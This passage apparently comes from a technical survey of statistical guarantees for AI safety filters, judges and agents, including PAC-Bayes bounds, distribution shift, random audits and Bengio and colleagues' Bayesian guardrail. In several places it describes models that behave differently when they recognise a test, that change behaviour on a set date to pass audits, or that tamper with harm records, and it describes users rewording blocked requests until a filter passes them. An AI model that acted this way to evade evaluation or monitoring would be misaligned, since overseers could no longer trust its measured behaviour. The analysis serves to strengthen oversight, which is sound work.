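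| Compressed adaptation of a pretrained network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Gibbs predictor with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Test error of the original network | 0.50% | 5.84% |

In both cases, the best surrogate has an ordinary test-set bound. The PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a certificate of 14.04%, so disagreement accounts for the other half of the 28.13%.

Much of this looseness is unavoidable, because the bound counts every disagreement as an error of the original model, even when only the surrogate is wrong. The Gibbs predictor erred on 11.33% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the original network on 5.84%, so they disagreed on at least 5.5%. Even with unlimited data, the bound would be at least 16.8%. This method therefore can't give a tight certificate for a model that is much better than its surrogate.

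Labels would help far more. Bazinet and colleagues measured disagreement on images that do have labels. If the original networks had the same error rates on those images as on the test images, testing them directly would have given about 0.7% for MNIST and 6.6% for CIFAR-10. Their method is useful when unlabelled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive.

Developers can also train the surrogate to imitate the original model on the unlabelled data. The disagreement bound must then hold for every possible surrogate, so the length of the surrogate's description counts twice. Bazinet and colleagues did this for two language models that classify Amazon reviews. They set aside some of the training data for validation and used 85% of the rest as unlabelled examples. On a loss that can't exceed 0.18, the bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, with a test loss of 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, with a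 test loss of 0.010.

### Fine-tuning, prompts and tools

The disagreement argument is also useful for updates. Bazinet and colleagues compared the two review classifiers with versions whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits, and bounded the difference in risk at about two percentage points. Suppose developers fine-tune a filter that has a test-set certificate of 5.8%. If the old and new versions disagree on 30 of 3,000 fresh messages, the disagreement rate is at most 1.5%, so the new version's risk is at most 5.8% + 1.5% = 7.3%. The certificate and the disagreement bound each hold with 95% confidence, so the 7.3% bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

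Developers with a PAC-Bayes certificate may not need fresh data after fine-tuning. The bound covers all posteriors, so they can recompute it on the old certification sample, as long as they keep the same prior and count the new model's whole distance from it. For the safety judges in the earlier section, they would count the bits of the new adaptor. If they fine-tune all the weights, describing the weights usually takes so many bits that the new certificate is vacuous.

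A judge's own prompt is part of the predictor. Lamb and colleagues note that the prompt adds no bits if developers fix it independently of the certification sample, but that developers must count its bits if they use the sample to choose it.

A new system prompt for the chatbot that the judge monitors leaves the judge unchanged but alters the answers it receives. Lamb and colleagues assume that the chatbot's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and distribution of user prompts stay the same between certification and deployment. If any of these changes, they require a new computation, which for an existing adaptor takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution.

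The pass takes little compute, but people have to label the new sample. Since the judge is fixed before anyone draws that sample, its developers can use an ordinary test-set bound. If the judge errs on 15% of 1,000 new examples, this bound puts its true error rate at no more than 17.9% with 95% confidence, while a PAC-Bayes bound for the 80-bit adaptor gives about 31%.

Giving an agent a new tool can require a new loss as well as a new sample. An agent that gains access to a web browser reads pages it didn't see before, and it can now make purchases or submit forms. If the old loss didn't count an unwanted purchase as a failure, the developers have to define a new loss before they can certify the agent with the browser.

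### When the mix of inputs changes

The i.i.d. assumption requires each kind of input to be as common in deployment as it was in the distribution that supplied the sample. That distribution may include adversarial prompts and long conversations, as Lamb and colleagues point out.

Suppose a filter has a certified risk of 1%. After release, a share w of its traffic is of a new kind, on which it errs with probability e, while the rest is like the certified traffic. The risk is then at most

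(1 − w)·1% + w·e

If a tenth of the traffic is new and the filter errs on 91% of it, the total risk can reach 10%, with 0.9% from the old traffic and 9.1% from the new. The certificate places no limit on e, the error rate on new traffic, so it is only safe to assume that the filter errs on all of it, which gives 10.9%.

Including a few examples of each kind of input doesn't solve the problem. If a kind made up 0.1% of the certified distribution, the filter could misclassify every input of that kind and still have a risk below 1%. Those errors would become important only when that kind grew to a tenth of the traffic.

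Users can cause such a shift deliberately. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, and someone keeps rewording a blocked request until it gets through. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of success within 100 attempts is 63%. Once that person shares a wording that works, other users can send it. A sample collected before the release can't represent this traffic, because people choose their wording in response to the filter.

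For agents, the dependence between steps also matters. Suppose an agent performs tasks of 50 steps each and errs on 1% of steps overall. If no task has more than one error, half of the tasks contain an error. If the errors are concentrated, as few as 1% of tasks may contain one. A certificate for the average error rate per step is consistent with both cases. An early mistake can also put the agent in a situation that was rare in testing, where further mistakes are more likely.

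Evaluators can avoid this problem by treating a whole task as one example, with a loss of 1 if anything goes wrong. The tasks still have to be independent, which they aren't if the agent keeps notes from one task to the next or changes files that later tasks use.

A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test creates another distribution shift. If every test input contains a cue that real inputs lack, such as an unrealistic company name, the certificate covers only inputs with that cue. A model could pass 30,000 tests and fail every time in deployment. If it recognizes only 90% of the tests, the other 3,000 still provide evidence about its normal behaviour. If it passes all 3,000, they support an upper limit of about 0.1% on its failure rate, compared with 0.01% for all 30,000. But evaluators usually don't know which tests the model recognized, and they can't find out by running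 more tests of the same kind.

### Bounds for a different distribution

Domain adaptation is the study of learning from one distribution, the source, for use on another, the target. *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context* (2015) covers the case where developers have labels only from the source. The situation is favourable when the two distributions are similar and the model does well on the source.

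*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) compares two bounds for this setting. One adds two terms to the source risk. The first term is the domain disagreement, the difference between how often two models drawn from the posterior disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. Developers can estimate it without target labels. The second term depends on how the models' errors differ between source and target, so computing it requires target labels. The learning algorithm in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) leaves this term out, on the assumption that it is negligible when the domain disagreement is small.

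That assumption can fail when a filter receives a new kind of message. Suppose users invent a harmless-looking code word for a drug. Every model in the posterior may classify messages with this word as safe. The models then agree as much on the target as on the source, so the domain disagreement stays low even though they are all wrong about these messages.

The other bound, from *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015), starts from the fact that with two classes, R(ρ) equals the joint error plus half the disagreement rate. The joint error is the probability that two models drawn from ρ both err. Developers can measure disagreement on unlabelled target data. The bound multiplies the joint error on the source by a factor that measures how much the target differs from the source. In the simplest version, this factor β is the largest ratio of a labelled input's frequency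 in the target to its frequency in the source. A third term covers target inputs that never occur in the source.

For the filter above, if the new kind of traffic has grown from 0.1% to 10%, β is 100, and even a joint error of 0.5% on the source adds 50 percentage points to the bound. If the new traffic was absent from the source, it falls under the third term, which can be as large as 10%. The bound is informative when the target consists of familiar inputs in somewhat different proportions. To confirm this, developers have to know β, which depends on target labels they don't have.

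### Inputs that an adversary can change slightly

*Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2023) certifies image classifiers against an attacker who may change each image by a limited amount. The change is measured by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The loss is 1 if any change smaller than r makes the classifier mislabel the image.

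Checking every possible change to an image is infeasible, so the experiments use randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier labels many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, and p is above 1/2, no change smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter it. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, as in the experiments, p = 90% protects against changes up to a distance of 0.64, and p = 99% up to 1.16.

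Mustafa and colleagues count an image as an error if the smoothed answer is wrong or if they can't show that it is stable within distance r. They put the average of this loss over the certification sample into the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. They trained the prior on half of the MNIST training data and 70% of the CIFAR-10 data, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for both. The computation is demanding because each of 300 networks drawn from the posterior has to classify about 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors.

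The certificate holds within distance r even against attackers who know the network and adapt to it, because the loss is already calculated for the worst change within that distance. But the original images must still come from the certified distribution, and the certificate covers only a smoothed Gibbs predictor. It also doesn't cover reworded messages, since a new wording isn't a small numerical change to the old one.

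### Sampling the deployment itself

Azuma's inequality, which Lotfi and colleagues used for the tokens of a text, is a martingale bound, so it allows the inputs to depend on everything that happened before. Suppose a system makes n decisions in turn, and evaluators label each one afterwards. Each decision has some probability of error given the history before it. With confidence 1 − δ, the average of these n probabilities is at most the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 decisions with an observed error rate of 1%, the bound is 2.2% at 95% confidence, even if users adapted throughout.

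That limit applies to the decisions already made. To say anything about future decisions, operators have to assume that conditions won't change much and keep checking. A bound for a fixed n fails too often if operators compute it every day and stop when the result looks good. A time-uniform bound holds on all days at once. One simple version assigns δ/(t(t + 1)) to day t, and these shares add up to δ. After a year this adds 11.8 nats, so with 100,000 labelled decisions and no errors, the limit rises from 0.003% to 0.015%.

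Labelling every decision is rarely possible, but auditors can draw messages at random from last week's log. If they choose each message independently, the draws are i.i.d. from the log, even if the messages depend on one another. An ordinary test-set bound then limits the error rate in that log. To certify an error rate of at most 1% for every week of a year, with 95% confidence overall, auditors need to check about 690 messages each week and find no errors.

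Random audits also address the risk that a model recognises when it is being tested. If auditors choose the messages after the model has answered, the inputs contain no cue that they will be audited. These audits require a model that is already in use, so a limited release is the natural time to begin them. A new attack can still succeed for a week before an audit reveals it, and a model that changes its behaviour on a certain date will pass every audit before then.

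Developers can also use the audited messages to update the model. The current model was fixed before the auditors drew their sample, so it is a valid prior for the update. The new PAC-Bayes certificate covers the updated model's risk on last week's messages.

### A bound for each decision

All the certificates discussed so far bound an average. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead propose bounding the probability of harm from each action before an agent takes it. They start with a countable list of theories about the world, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Each theory has a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as observations arrive.

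The main result doesn't need i.i.d. data. If the true theory is on the list of candidate theories, the inverse of its posterior weight never increases on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this inverse to a share price on which nobody can expect to make a profit. The probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight.

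A guardrail can use this by ranking the theories by posterior weight and keeping each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. The highest probability of harm under any kept theory is then an upper bound on the true probability, and the guardrail can reject the action if this bound exceeds a threshold.

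Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and under them an action has a 0.1%, 2% and 60% chance of causing harm, respectively. With α = 0.05, the procedure keeps the first two theories and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and the bound is 60%. At δ = 0.05, the guarantee for α = 0.005 holds only if the true theory's prior weight was above 10%.

This requirement is much stronger than those on a PAC-Bayes prior, where a poor choice only loosens the certificate. Here, the guarantee can fail if the true theory has too little prior weight, and the developers can't check this because they don't know which theory is true. A very small α makes the guarantee more likely to hold, but the guardrail then keeps many implausible theories and may reject nearly every action.

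Bengio and colleagues observed this in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 rounds. The rewards depended on a hidden list of ten binary digits, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent began with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists, so the guarantee is informative only when α is below about 0.001. With α close to 0, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost all actions, so the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent.

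Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the risk of a whole task very well. If every action in the game had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds would be 93%.

The method also depends on accurate records of harm. One theory may predict actual harm, and another may predict only what the monitoring system records. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are correct, so the data can't favour the theory of actual harm. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both. If it does, and the theory of actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail could reject the first attempt to tamper.

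Nobody can yet compute these posteriors for realistic theories of the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate them, but the approximation can be wrong, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the approximation underestimates.
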